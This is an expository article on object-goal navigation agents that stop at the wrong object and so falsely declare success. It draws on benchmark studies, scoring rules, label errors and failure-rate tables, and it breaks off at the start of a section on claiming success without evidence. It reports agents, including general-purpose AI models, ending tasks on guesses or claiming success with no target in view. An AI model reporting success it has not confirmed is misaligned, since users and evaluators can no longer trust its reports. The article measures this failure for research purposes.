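# False success declarations by navigating agents when the target object is absent or misdetected

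## How an agent searches for an object and how the search ends

In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), an agent starts at a random point in a building it has never seen and receives the name of a kind of object, such as "bed" or "towel". It must find any one object of that kind and stop next to it. The agent may be a physical robot, but most of the experiments that researchers compare with one another run in simulation, inside 3D scans of real homes and offices. There, a computer can run thousands of searches and check each one against the known positions of the objects.

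The agent ends the search itself by taking a special stop action, which amounts to claiming that the target is at its current location. It gets no external signal that it has arrived. A false success declaration occurs when the agent stops where the target is not present. The agent may have mistaken another object for the target, or the building may not contain the target.

### The task and the stop action

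In some early work, the simulator ended the episode and counted a success as soon as the agent came near enough to the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a set of recommendations from a working group on method, advised against this because it cannot distinguish an agent that recognises the goal from one that happens to walk past it. The paper called for a dedicated action, DONE, and for a score based on where the agent stands when it takes that action, even if it was in a better position earlier. An episode without a DONE would count as a failure however close the agent had come.

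ObjectNav adopted this rule. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), the task definition that later benchmarks build on, lists "intentionality" first among its conditions for success. The agent must issue a stop to indicate that it "believes" (quotation marks in the original) it has reached the object.

In the usual setting today, the agent receives at each step a colour image, a depth image (which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows) and its own position and heading relative to the starting point. It then picks one of six actions: move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt the camera 30 degrees up or down, or stop. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya et al., 2024) and *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2026) both allow 500 steps. Each turn counts as a step, so a full look around on the spot takes twelve. The agent fails if it uses up its steps without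 stopping. Stopping ends the search for good, even if the agent is wrong and one more step would have shown the mistake.

Nearly all test episodes come from a few collections of scanned buildings. Matterport3D (MP3D) covers 90 buildings, including homes, churches and universities, and its ObjectNav benchmark has 21 goal categories. Gibson has 572 scanned spaces, of which 35, all homes, have object labels. The benchmark on Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D) has only six goal categories, and its validation set has 2,000 episodes in version 1 and 1,000 in version 2. HM3D-OVON, by Yokoyama and colleagues, also uses HM3D scans but has 379 categories. OVON stands for open-vocabulary ObjectNav, in which the goal can be any object that a phrase can describe. In one part of HM3D-OVON's validation set, every goal is an object that was never a target in training and does not resemble any that was.

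### How benchmarks score a stop

Batra and colleagues recommend counting a stop as a success if the agent is within one metre of the object's surface, at a place where the object is visible. They also allow a lenient reading of "visible", under which the agent need only be able to see the object from that spot by turning or tilting its camera. In practice, the benchmark's designers compute a set of valid viewpoints around each object in advance, and the simulator checks whether the agent has stopped at or very near one of them. The 2020 challenge on the Habitat simulator measured walking distance to the viewpoint, so that an agent on the wrong side of a wall does not count as near it.

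All this assumes that the labels in the scans are correct, but some are not. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on HM3D-OVON were marked down for stopping at a couch that an annotator had labelled "sofa", and so reports results under a corrected criterion alongside the official one.

Two numbers summarise a test. The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that end with an accepted stop. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which Anderson and colleagues introduced, also takes account of how directly the agent got there:

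$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{S_1 r_1 + S_2 r_2 + \dots + S_N r_N}{N}, \qquad r_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path from the start to the nearest instance of the target, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. The ratio r_i is 1 when the agent takes the shortest path and decreases as its path gets longer. Suppose a test has three episodes, each with a target bed 10 metres from the start. In the first, the agent walks 12.5 metres and stops at the bed, which scores 10/12.5 = 0.8. In the second, it walks 9 metres and stops at a sofa. In the third, it wanders until it runs out of steps. The second and third episodes score 0, so SR is 33% and SPL is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

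Researchers call the second kind of failure a false stop: the episode ends because the agent accepted something that is not the target. SR and SPL both score a false stop as zero, the same as running out of steps, so an agent that doubts it has found the target loses nothing by stopping instead of letting the episode time out. Batra and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in 2020, pointing out that an agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius scores the same zero as one that never leaves the starting point.

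SPL also sets a standard that no searching agent can meet because, as Liu and colleagues object, only someone who already knows where the object is can follow the shortest path. When they replaced the shortest-path length ℓ_i with the distance that a systematic explorer covers on the same episode, their own system's score on the unseen categories of HM3D-OVON rose from 36.5% to 50.7%, with no change in its behaviour. A low SPL is therefore weak evidence of bad searching, and SR is the better guide to whether agents stop in the right place.

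The formula also assumes that the target exists. If the building contains no bed, ℓ_i is undefined. The standard benchmarks avoid this problem by including only targets that exist. The 2020 Habitat challenge excluded every object that had no valid viewpoint. Yokoyama and colleagues require at least one instance of the target on the floor where the agent starts, between 1 and 30 metres away by the shortest path, and large enough to fill 5% of the camera image from somewhere within a metre of it. An agent in these tests can rely on the target being present, and it has no action for reporting that the target is absent. Testing agents on absent targets requires different episodes and a different scoring rule.

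### Three kinds of system

Modular systems divide the search among separate components. *VLFM* (2023) introduced a modular system of the same name that later papers still use as a baseline. It uses depth images to build a map of the floor seen from above and marks the frontiers, the edges where explored floor meets the unknown. A vision-language model scores how well the current camera image matches a prompt such as "Find the picture", and the system records the score on a second map. The agent heads for the frontier with the highest value. Meanwhile, an open-vocabulary detector, a model that draws boxes around whatever object a text prompt names, examines the images and gives each box a confidence score. If a score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system treats the box as real and the object becomes a candidate. VLFM then stops exploring, works out the candidate's position from the depth image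 and, as *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (2024) explains, uses that point as the next waypoint. On arrival it calls stop. In the plain version of this design, no component checks the candidate again before the episode ends. Much depends on the choice of detector. Yokoyama and colleagues replaced VLFM's original detector, Grounding DINO, with OWLv2 because it did better in their tests.

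A second approach replaces most of this machinery with a single vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Developers fine-tune the VLM on recorded searches by an expert, usually a program with access to the scene's labels, until it can predict the expert's next action from the goal and the images so far. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on about 3.1 million such demonstrations, some 250 million images in all. In a policy of this kind stop is simply one of the possible next actions, and the agent stops when the model predicts it. There need be no box, no score and no threshold for anyone to inspect. The training is also lopsided. By the totals that Liu and colleagues give, a demonstration averages about 80 images, and exactly one of them, the last, comes with a stop. They describe an episode in which LightNav-0, a recent policy of this type, was looking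 for a flower vase. It came within 25 cm of the vase at step 40 with the vase in view, turned away, and stopped 7.4 metres from it at step 280. (Their own system adds a second model that writes down, before each action, which objects are in view and roughly how far off the goal is. One can then at least read what the stop rested on.)

The newest systems use a general-purpose model with no navigation training, which moves the agent by calling tools. A program called the harness gives the model a list of functions and returns their results. *AgenticNav* (2026) provides four tools, for measuring depth, recalling earlier views, moving and stopping. The bare baseline in *ZeroVLN* (2026) has tools to go forward, go back, turn and stop. Its stop tool takes a reason as an argument, and the harness gives the model no signal of whether it has succeeded. In both systems the agent follows a described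 route rather than searching for an object, but in either task the episode ends when the model calls the stop tool. *NavGPT-3* (2026), also on route-following, uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 as a planner that directs a smaller navigation model. A stop by the smaller model only returns control to the planner, while the planner's call to end the episode is final.

*HarnessVLN* (Chen, Che and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ObjectNav. The model can request a stop, but the harness grants the request only if its stored evidence supports the target's identity, the distance to it and the completion of the task. Otherwise, the agent looks again or moves closer. The system still relies on Grounding DINO to locate objects in the image, so using a general-purpose model to direct the agent does not eliminate the detector or its mistakes.

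Chen and colleagues list published results for all three kinds, from which the table takes one system each. The figures are percentages.

| System | Kind | SR, HM3D v2 | SPL, HM3D v2 | SR, HM3D-OVON | SPL, HM3D-OVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | modular | 63.6 | 32.5 | 38.5 | 22.2 |
| Uni-NaVid | fine-tuned VLM | 73.7 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
| HarnessVLN | tool calls | 76.0 | 37.9 | 59.3 | 36.6 |

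The table does not settle which design is best, because the systems date from 2023, 2025 and 2026 and the models inside them improved over those years. Results also depend on who runs the test. When Liu and colleagues ran the two older systems on 1,000 six-category HM3D episodes under the benchmark's own criterion, VLFM reached 64.7% and Uni-NaVid 62.5%, which reverses their ranking in the table. Even the best of these systems fails in about a quarter of episodes on six familiar categories and in about four out of ten with an open vocabulary.

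### A search for a bed

Wu and colleagues open their paper with a picture of an agent that is looking for a bed and mistakes a distant, partly hidden sofa for one. An added checking layer catches the error. In a plain modular system, which has no such layer, the same scene would go roughly as follows (the distances and step counts are invented).

The agent starts in a hallway. It makes a full turn in twelve steps, finds two frontiers, and heads for the one the map ranks higher. At step 50 it reaches the door of a living room, where the camera catches about half of a sofa behind a table at the far end. The detector, prompted with "bed", draws a box around the sofa and gives it a high score. The score is above the threshold, so the sofa becomes the candidate. The depth image places it six metres away. The agent drops the remaining frontiers, walks around the table, and reaches the sofa at step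 85. The sofa now fills the image, and a person would easily see the error, but the system accepted the detection at the door and doesn't check it again before calling stop.

The simulator finds the nearest bed in the next room, nine metres away on foot. S_i is 0, so the episode contributes 0 to SPL. The agent had 415 steps left, more than enough to walk there. In the log, the episode looks the same as a search that ran out of time unless someone sorts the failures by cause.

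The sofa error is not an isolated case. On HM3D v2, Wu and colleagues collected the cases where the detector proposed a sofa when the target was a bed. A rule that relied on the detector alone accepted the sofa in 79.2% of them.

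## What counts as a false declaration of success

A false success declaration occurs when an agent claims to have found the target and no instance of the target is there. It is only one of several mistakes that can make an episode fail. The lenient visibility standard from Batra and colleagues is a workable test of whether a target is there, since it requires only that the agent be able to see one from where it stopped. Only the moment of the claim matters. An agent looking for a bed that stops at a sofa, with no bed visible from there, has made a false declaration even if it passed a real bed earlier or had good reasons for taking the sofa for a bed.

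### Six ways a search can end

If an agent can also answer "not found", a search has six possible endings.

| | Agent answers "found" | Agent answers "not found" | Budget runs out with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Success if the agent is at a target; otherwise a false success declaration | False report of absence | Timeout |
| **Target absent** | False success declaration | Correct report of absence | Timeout |

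If an agent is asked to find a bed in a building that has none, any "found" declaration is false, wherever the agent stands. If the building does have a bed, the declaration may be true or false, and someone has to compare the agent's position with the bed's to tell. A timeout involves no false claim in either case, but when there is no bed, the person who asked doesn't learn that the bed is absent.

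Standard ObjectNav tests have no absent targets and no "not found" answer, so they use only the outer two cells in the top row. In these tests, an agent that has looked everywhere can either keep walking until its steps run out or stop somewhere. This complicates the definition, since an agent may stop because it has given up.

A policy that outputs only actions can declare success only by stopping. A general-purpose model also writes text, which may contradict the stop. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, gave commercial models little more than a camera view and basic movement commands. They then examined 18 route-following episodes that Claude Opus 5.5 had failed. All 18 ended with a voluntary stop, but the agent claimed success in only one closing message. In 15 it wrote that it could not confirm its arrival, and in two that it had not reached the goal.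 In one message it wrote, "I never actually saw a bathroom, so I'm not sure I reached the goal."

The sample is small, the task was following directions, and a second copy of the same model sorted the episodes without a human check. Still, the two admitted failures are clearly not false declarations, although the benchmark scores them the same as confident errors. The 15 hedged messages are harder to classify because the agent ended the task on a guess. If a robot sent its owner only a "task complete" signal, that guess would become a false claim.

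### Rejecting, walking past and running out of time

Three other failures often appear in the same statistics. A false reject occurs when the agent detects a real target and then dismisses it, for example because a second check mistakes the bed for a sofa. A timeout occurs when the episode ends without an answer. Walking past means the agent came close to the target but never recognised it.

After falsely rejecting a target or walking past it, an agent may still find another instance and succeed, wander until its budget runs out, or stop at the wrong thing. Counting episodes by how they end therefore gives different totals from counting them by their first mistake. LightNav-0's search for the flower vase, for example, could accurately be counted as either a missed target or a wrong stop.

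Liu and colleagues record whether an agent reached the goal separately from how a failed episode ended. An agent has "reached" the goal if any point on its path lies within 0.25 metres' walking distance of an accepted viewpoint. A failure is either a wrong stop or a timeout, whether or not the agent reached the goal. Two more of their LightNav-0 episodes count as wrong stops after reaching the goal, but the agent's declarations may not have been equally false. In one, the agent came within a centimetre of a rug, kept going and stopped 1.3 metres away. In the other, it came within two centimetres of a kitchen cabinet and eventually stopped 9.2 metres from it. The agent may well have had the rug in view when it stopped, in which case its claim was roughly true but its position was off. The cabinet was probably out of sight at 9.2 metres.

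### What the agent can be standing in front of

Wrong stops differ in what the agent would find if it looked again.

An agent can falsely declare success at a **confuser**, an object it mistakes for the target. The standard case is a sofa accepted as a bed. *SkillNav* (2026), which tested a modular-style system with two different VLMs, lists a switched-off television, a bed conflated with a sofa and a small plant on a cluttered shelf as the targets most prone to misidentification. Changing the VLM raised the success rate on television screens from 57.0% to 73.3% and on beds by 10.3 points, while sofas hardly changed. This is good evidence that recognition limits performance on those targets, but weaker evidence of false declarations, because the success rate for beds falls both when the agent stops at a sofa it takes for a bed and when it walks past a bed it takes for a sofa.

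An agent can also declare success when nothing relevant is in view. In one HM3D-OVON episode, the system built by Liu and colleagues was looking for a book. At step 450 its perception model reported a book less than half a metre away, although none was in view, and the agent stopped 13.2 metres from the goal. Liu and colleagues do not identify any look-alike that would explain the report. This is as much a false declaration as the sofa case, but a developer cannot prevent it simply by teaching the system to tell two similar objects apart.

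When a task asks for a particular object, a declaration of success is false if the agent stops at the right category of object but the wrong instance. This error can't happen in ObjectNav, where any object of the requested category counts. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one route-following instruction ended at a fire extinguisher. The agent followed a red carpet through six rooms and stopped beside a real fire extinguisher, 34 metres from the intended one. The stop was wrong because the instruction specified a particular extinguisher, but it would have been a success if the request had been "find a fire extinguisher".

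An agent can find the right object but stop too far from it. *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent sent to find a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments in GOAT-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent looks for a series of targets, each given by category, description or photograph. The agent identified the right bookcase and its movement controller reported arrival, but the agent stopped 0.73 metres from the reference position. The limit was 0.25 metres, so the episode failed.

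Sheng and colleagues report that every failure they recorded was of this type, with the right target but the wrong distance. This is weak evidence about unaided agents, because their agent could question a guide, a second model that knew where the target was. In the bookcase episode, the guide had confirmed the object's identity. Success depended partly on this help, falling from 100% to 69% on their 100 HM3D-OVON episodes when they ended each episode at the agent's first request to confirm its arrival.

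A stop at 0.73 metres from the right bookcase is a positioning error, and it would be odd to call it a false declaration. Someone who went to the robot would find the bookcase. Whether it counts as a failure at all depends on the benchmark. The limit that Sheng and colleagues used was 0.1 metres for HM3D v2 and 0.25 metres for HM3D-OVON, while Zhou and colleagues allowed 1 metre throughout their ObjectNav tests. (These distances run to the nearest accepted viewpoint, which is itself some way from the object.)

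People also fail under tight distance limits. Zhou and colleagues had one volunteer per benchmark steer through 100 episodes with the same interface as the models. On HM3D v2, the volunteer succeeded in 55% of episodes at a limit of 0.1 metres, 77% at 0.25 metres and 89% at 1 metre, but estimated their success rate at over 95%. That estimate may be generous, but the volunteer could see the screen and is unlikely to have mistaken the target in nearly half the episodes, so most of the failures at 0.1 metres must come from where the volunteer stopped.

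Some stops are hard to classify. Chen and colleagues show an episode with the goal "picture" in which their harness measured a depth of 1.20 metres to the object the model had picked out. The harness allows a stop at up to 2.5 metres by that measure, so it accepted the stop. The benchmark put the nearest goal 2.15 metres away and scored the episode as a failure. The agent may have been looking at the right picture from too far away, or at a different picture that the annotators had missed or labelled as something else.

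### Stops that the benchmark wrongly rejects

If the annotators missed the picture, the agent was right to stop and was wrongly scored as failing. Zhou and colleagues document two clear cases of a correct stop scored as a failure, both from Claude Opus 5.5. In an HM3D v1 building, the agent stopped in front of a television that was missing from the scene's annotations. The nearest annotated television was 11.3 metres away, and the nearest accepted viewpoint was a 17.96-metre walk away. By distance alone, this looks like a worse false declaration than the book. In an MP3D building, the agent stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view. The annotators had labelled the sink, but all the accepted viewpoints were on other sides of the island. The nearest was 1.61 metres away, so the stop failed even under the 1-metre limit.

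The problem affects more than two episodes. *STRIVE* (2025) shows episodes in HM3D and MP3D in which the agent finds a real but unannotated target and scores zero. *FOM-Nav* (2025) reports missing and mislabeled objects in MP3D and HM3D v1. It finds better labels in HM3D v2, but several of the stored viewpoints there seem to have the wrong height. This makes the simulator's 3D distance too large, so agents that correctly reach the target are marked as failing. *FOM-Nav* fixes this by measuring only the horizontal distance.

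Liu and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit, which covers several benchmarks, and found two defects. The first is inconsistent naming, as with the couch labelled "sofa". Annotators typed object names freely, but the official HM3D-OVON rule credits a stop only if the annotated name matches the goal word. Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 raw labels into 540 classes and credited a stop at any object in the goal's class.

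The second defect is that some goal objects have no label, as with the television, and some labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues compared rendered images of the scenes with the annotations and flagged a category in a building when they saw repeated evidence of either error. They then dropped every episode whose goal was a flagged category in that building. This cut the part of HM3D-OVON with unseen goal categories from 3,000 episodes to 2,309, a loss of 23%. The verdicts on the dropped episodes can't be trusted, but the share of episodes with a wrong verdict must be smaller than 23%, because an agent may stop at a correctly labelled bed in a building where other beds lack labels.

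The share of episodes kept varies widely by benchmark. Liu and colleagues report that the six-category HM3D set keeps 905 of its 1,000 episodes and the 21-category MP3D set keeps 1,078 of 2,195. The cuts also include episodes with no reachable viewpoint under the new rule. *MarvisNav* (2026) describes a separate manual check of the 1,000 HM3D v2 validation episodes, which found faults in 52. Some had holes in the scan or mismatched labels. In others, the part of the building that the agent could reach contained no valid target, so the benchmark scored absent-target episodes as ordinary ones. In these episodes, the agent can only time out or make a false declaration.

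A useful test of a scoring rule is to run it on a searcher that can't misidentify anything. Liu and colleagues did this with the expert program behind their training demonstrations, which reads the goal's identity from the scene's labels. It succeeded in 72% of all 3,000 episodes under the official rule and in 96% of the remaining 2,309 under the corrected rule. The 24-point gap doesn't directly measure wrongful rejections, because the two rates cover different sets of episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to stops at objects that count as the goal under their merged classes but not under the official rule. The 96% is also partly due to the set-up, because the program chose where to stop using the same merged classes that were used to score it.

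Deciding which classes to merge is also a judgement, because a class that is too broad hides real mistakes. If a vocabulary put armchairs and sofas together, an agent that confused them would still be scored as successful. But the correction also requires the goal to fill at least 5% of the image from the accepted viewpoint, and it lowers Uni-NaVid's success rate on six-category HM3D by 13.5 points, to 49.0%. Wrong labels can also inflate a score. If an annotator has marked a bench as a bed, an agent that makes the same mistake gets a success for a false declaration.

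### A daybed made up as a sofa

Suppose the goal is "bed" and the building's living room contains a daybed, a single mattress on a frame with cushions along the wall for sitting. The agent stops in front of it and answers "found". The building's other bed is upstairs.

Neither exact matching nor merging classes establishes whether the agent's claim was false. Under exact matching, the agent succeeds if the annotator typed "bed" and fails if the annotator typed "sofa" or "daybed". With merged classes, the result depends on whether whoever drew up the classes put "daybed" with the beds or with the sofas.

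The request is a better guide to whether the daybed counts as a bed. Someone who wants a place for a guest to sleep would accept the daybed, but someone who wants the robot to change the sheets in the bedroom would not. If the request says only "bed", both readings are possible, so a careful count should set the episode aside as disputed. Zhou and colleagues did this with one of their ObjectNav failures, putting it in its own category. The ordinary sofa from Wu and colleagues is not a disputed case, because nobody who asked for a bed would accept it on a closer look.

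Whether the claim is true here depends only on the object and the request, not on how the agent came to its answer. The agent may have seen the mattress, or it may have glimpsed a vague long shape from the doorway and guessed. Guessing would be poor practice, and in another living room it would produce a false declaration.

The daybed is a bigger problem when the test is about absence. If there is no bed upstairs and the designer has listed the building as having no bed, "found" at the daybed counts as a false declaration and "not found" counts as correct. A user might reverse both judgments. Any borderline or unlabeled object in the building can undermine the claim that the target is absent.

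### Which failure counts can be read as false declarations

Of the published categories, "false stop" as Wu and colleagues use it fits the definition most closely. They assign a cause to each of VLFM's failed episodes and count false stops (19.4% of episodes) separately from false rejects (13.8%). The false-stop figure still relies on the benchmark's labels, so it may include some stops at unlabelled beds. MarvisNav's count of failures due to false-positive detections (a majority on each of its three benchmarks) is also usable, with the same caveat.

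"Wrong stop" and "incorrect stop" are broader terms than "false declaration of success". *RTNav* (2026) separates incorrect stops from timeouts and finds that timeouts make up most of its failures on HM3D v1 and v2. Its incorrect stops include stops too far from the right object, so their number is an upper limit on false declarations.

One system's results allow an estimate of how far the true number lies below the ceiling. The full system of Liu and colleagues failed 703 of the 2,309 clean episodes, 509 times by stopping and 194 times by running out of steps. Of the 509 wrong stops, 241 were false declarations, in which the perception model reported a goal that was not in view. Another 183 were positioning errors, in which the goal was in view but the model underestimated its distance. Liu and colleagues placed the remaining 85 in mixed groups that include some stops with the goal neither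 in view nor reported. The number of false declarations therefore lies between about 241 and 326, and counting all 509 wrong stops would overstate it by at least half. The check used only the last image before the stop, so in a few of the 241 cases the goal may have been just outside the frame.

Some figures cannot be converted into a rate of false success declarations. *BeliefMapNav* (2025) attributes 48.32% of its failures on HM3D to the detector, but that share combines false positives, which can end a search at the wrong object, with false negatives, which make the agent miss the right one.

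Success rates are even less informative, and the problem grows as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues used a model, with no independent human check, to sort 63 ObjectNav failures by Claude Opus 5.5 from one run on each of three benchmarks. In 39 failures the target was visible, which does not prove that the agent had approached it properly. Five were wrong targets, 16 were unfinished searches, two had goals that the agent could not reach, and one was the disputed category. The unfinished searches may also include false declarations, because an agent that gives up has to use the same stop action as one that has found its target. Five is therefore a minimum for the number of false declarations, and counting all 63 failures would greatly overstate it.

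## How often agents stop at the wrong object

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct count of false stops on a standard benchmark. They assigned a single cause to each failure of VLFM, the modular system that stops at whatever its detector accepts, on the 1,000 validation episodes of HM3D v2.

| Outcome | Share of all episodes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 63.6% | – |
| False stop | 19.4% | 53% |
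| False reject | 13.8% | 38% |
| Exploration failure and other | 3.2% | 9% |

About one search in five ended at the wrong object, and false stops made up more than half of all failures. Allowing for sampling error over 1,000 episodes, the true rate is between about 17% and 22%.

VLFM accepted an object and stopped at it in at least 83.0% of episodes (63.6% successes plus 19.4% false stops). The false stops are 23% of that total, so nearly one in four of its claims to have found the target was wrong.

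### One cause per episode

A single episode can contain several mistakes, so Wu and colleagues check the causes in a fixed order and assign the first one that applies. They check first for a false stop, then for a false reject, which requires only one dismissed or abandoned target. An exploration failure means the agent never detected a real target within its budget. "Other" covers collisions and episodes that timed out while the agent was still considering a candidate.

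Suppose an agent looking for a bed detects a real one at step 40, loses sight of it behind a door frame, and stops at a sofa at step 200. It has made both a false reject and a false stop, but the table records only the false stop. If it had walked past the sofa as well and run out of steps, the table would record a false reject. No other cause takes priority over a false stop, so the 19.4% includes every episode that ended in one. The 13.8% is a minimum for the episodes in which the agent found a real target and let it go. Reversing the order would move some episodes from the false-stop row to the false-reject row, but the paper does not report how many contained both errors.

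The rule also hides weak exploration. When an agent stops at a sofa at step 85, we can't tell whether it would have found the bed in its remaining 415 steps, so the table can't show how often VLFM would come across the target. Wu and colleagues attribute over 90% of the failures to the stopping decision. But when they added their own checking layer to VLFM, false stops and false rejects together fell by 17.5 points while success rose by only 2.5. The remaining 15 points moved to the bottom row, as searches that no longer ended at the wrong object ran out of time or failed in some other way. The 19.4% is a sound measure of how often VLFM makes a false claim, but it greatly overstates how many more targets VLFM would find without those claims.

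The scheme also has no category for an agent that identifies the right object but stops too far from it. If such episodes were counted as false stops, as stops at unlabelled targets may have been, the true share of stops at wrong objects is a little lower than 19.4%.

### Sofas, stools and sinks

Wu and colleagues tested several object confusions on HM3D v2. The rule that relied on the detector alone accepted 79.2% of the sofas proposed as beds, 70.6% of the stools proposed as chairs, 64.8% of the sinks proposed as toilets, and 46.3% of all other confusions combined.

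These rates are several times higher than 19.4% because they have a different denominator. The 19.4% is a share of all episodes, including the many in which the detector never mistook anything for the target. The 79.2% is a share of only the cases where the detector had already labeled a sofa as a bed, so it measures how often that mistake leads to a stop.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent carries out 200 searches for a bed, and the detector labels a sofa as a bed once in each of 30 searches. If the agent accepts 79.2% of these sofas, about 24 searches, or 12% of the 200, end at a sofa. If the detector made this mistake in only three searches, about 1% of the 200 would end at a sofa, but the acceptance rate would still be 79.2%. Converting that rate into a share of episodes requires knowing how often the detector labels a sofa as a bed during a search for a bed, which the paper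 does not report.

The rate of false acceptances also depends on which cases are tested. The finished checking layer accepted 7.5% of non-target candidates across a large held-out set of detections, but 19.6% to 35.4% of those in the four confusion groups. Wu and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are not comparable. The gap probably arises because the confusion groups leave out the easily dismissed candidates, which Wu and colleagues observe make up most of the detector's non-target proposals in their training data.

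The rule that trusts the detector accepts fewer than 100% of the sofas the detector proposes, partly because the paper's denominator includes cases that do not count as acceptances, where the agent lost track of the sofa or the episode ended before the agent decided.

### Fourteen general-purpose models

Zhou and colleagues tested fourteen commercial models on 100 ObjectNav episodes from each of three benchmarks, without giving them a depth image, map or separate detector. They told each model to stop only when it could see the target and was right next to it, and warned that a stop was permanent.

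The study reports two scores. The success rate counts a stop within 1 metre of an accepted viewpoint. Some correct stops look wrong because the annotations are incomplete, so the visibility-adjusted rate also counts a stop farther away if the target appears in any of the last three images the agent received before stopping. The "left over" columns below show 100% minus the adjusted rate. All figures are percentages and also equal the number of episodes.

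| Model | SR, HM3D v2 | Adjusted | Left over | SR, MP3D | Adjusted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 75 | 25 | 41 | 66 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69 | 74 | 26 | 46 | 69 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 83 | 17 | 46 | 74 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 68 | 72 | 28 | 53 | 74 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 85 | 15 | 52 | 74 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67 | 75 | 25 | 51 | 73 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 | 73 | 80 | 20 | 52 | 76 | 24 |
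| Claude Fable 5 | 84 | 89 | 11 | 60 | 83 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 90 | 10 | 55 | 81 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 83 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89 | 96 | 4 | 62 | 86 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 95 | 5 | 66 | 89 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88 | 92 | 8 | 69 | 88 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87 | 91 | 9 | 63 | 85 | 15 |
| Human tester | 89 | 93 | 7 | 71 | 85 | 15 |

The third benchmark, HM3D v1, gave similar results. GPT-6 Astra scored 81% there, or 94% adjusted, and the human tester 85% and 97%.

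The remainder is an upper bound on false stops. It includes every stop with no target in sight, but also stops where the images were too unclear to judge, episodes where the agent never stopped, and episodes where no path led to the target. So on HM3D v2, GPT-6 Astra made a false stop in at most 5 episodes out of 100, well below the 19.4% for VLFM, although the two studies used different sets of episodes and somewhat different success rules. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the bound of 28% is too loose to compare with VLFM's rate.

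The image checks described in the paper give a tighter bound on false stops for the fourteen models together. Across all three benchmarks, their remainders add up to 749 of 4,200 episodes, or 18%. To compute the adjusted scores, Zhou and colleagues had a separate copy of Claude Opus 5.5 examine 953 stops from 48 runs, all more than 1 metre from an accepted viewpoint. It found the target visible in 699, not visible in 129 and uncertain in 125. If the 48 runs include all 42 runs in the scores above, as the totals suggest, then at most 254 of the 749 episodes can be stops without a confirmed target. In the other 495 or more, the agent would have either never stopped or had no path to the target. False stops would then average at most about 6% of episodes. The paper does not break these counts down by model, so the tighter bound cannot be applied to any single model.

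These bounds all depend on the checker being right. If it mistakes a sofa for a bed, as the navigating agent may have done, it counts a false stop as a success and makes the bound too low. The risk is greatest for the Claude Opus 5.5 row, where the same model did the searching and the checking. No human reviewed its judgments. The checker also gives credit when a real bed is visible somewhere in the image, even if the agent was standing in front of a sofa it mistook for the bed.

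Claude Opus 5.5 probably has a false-stop rate between about 2% and 9% on its 300 ObjectNav episodes. The lower bound, 1.7%, counts only the five wrong targets found in the review of its failures, and the upper bound, 9.3%, counts all 28 failures left under the adjusted score. The true rate depends mainly on how many of its 16 unfinished searches ended with a stop at some object.

Where a paper gives only a success rate, the bound on false stops is much looser. In the original HM3D-OVON tests, Yokoyama and colleagues found that VLFM succeeded in 32.4% to 35.2% of episodes across the benchmark's three sets of goal categories, so up to about two thirds of its searches could have ended in a false stop. Their trained policy did 11.9 to 23.0 points worse on categories not seen in training than on familiar ones. Adding an open-vocabulary detector and a module that steered the agent straight to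 detected objects raised success on the unfamiliar categories by 9.6 to 18.8 points. This suggests that recognition was a large part of the problem in 2024 but, as with SkillNav's results, does not show how many failures were false stops.

### How much 100 episodes can show

A score from 100 episodes is an estimate with a wide margin. If an agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured over n episodes is

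$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For GPT-6 Astra's 91% on HM3D v2, this is the square root of 0.91 × 0.09 / 100, or about 2.9 points. Small shares need a slightly different calculation, because a margin of two standard errors around 5% runs almost down to zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction for this, gives the following 95% ranges:

| Measure | Observed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
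| GPT-6 Astra, SR, HM3D v2 | 91% | 84–95% |
| GPT-6 Astra, left over, HM3D v2 | 5% | 2–11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, left over, MP3D | 11% | 6–19% |
| Human tester, left over, HM3D v2 | 7% | 3–14% |

GPT-6 Astra appears to beat the human tester on HM3D v2 by two episodes, which is well within chance. The models and the human ran the same episodes, so comparing them episode by episode would be more precise, but a difference of two would not be reliable on any test. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and VLFM is more reliable, since the top of the range for Astra's remainder (11%) is below the bottom of the range for VLFM's false stops (17%).

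These ranges account only for variation from the choice of episodes. A general-purpose model can also behave differently when it repeats the same search, and each ObjectNav score comes from a single run. Zhou and colleagues repeated their route-following test three times per model, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 75.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. The human figures come from one volunteer per benchmark, so they don't measure how much people differ.

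### Claiming success without evidence

In ObjectNav, an agent may end the search with the same action whether it has given up or is confident it has found the target. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases with a test called VIGIL. (This is a different group from the one that built HarnessVLN.) At the end of each episode, the agent writes a report that gives a status, such as "success" or "fail", and a program compares the status with the true state of the simulated house.

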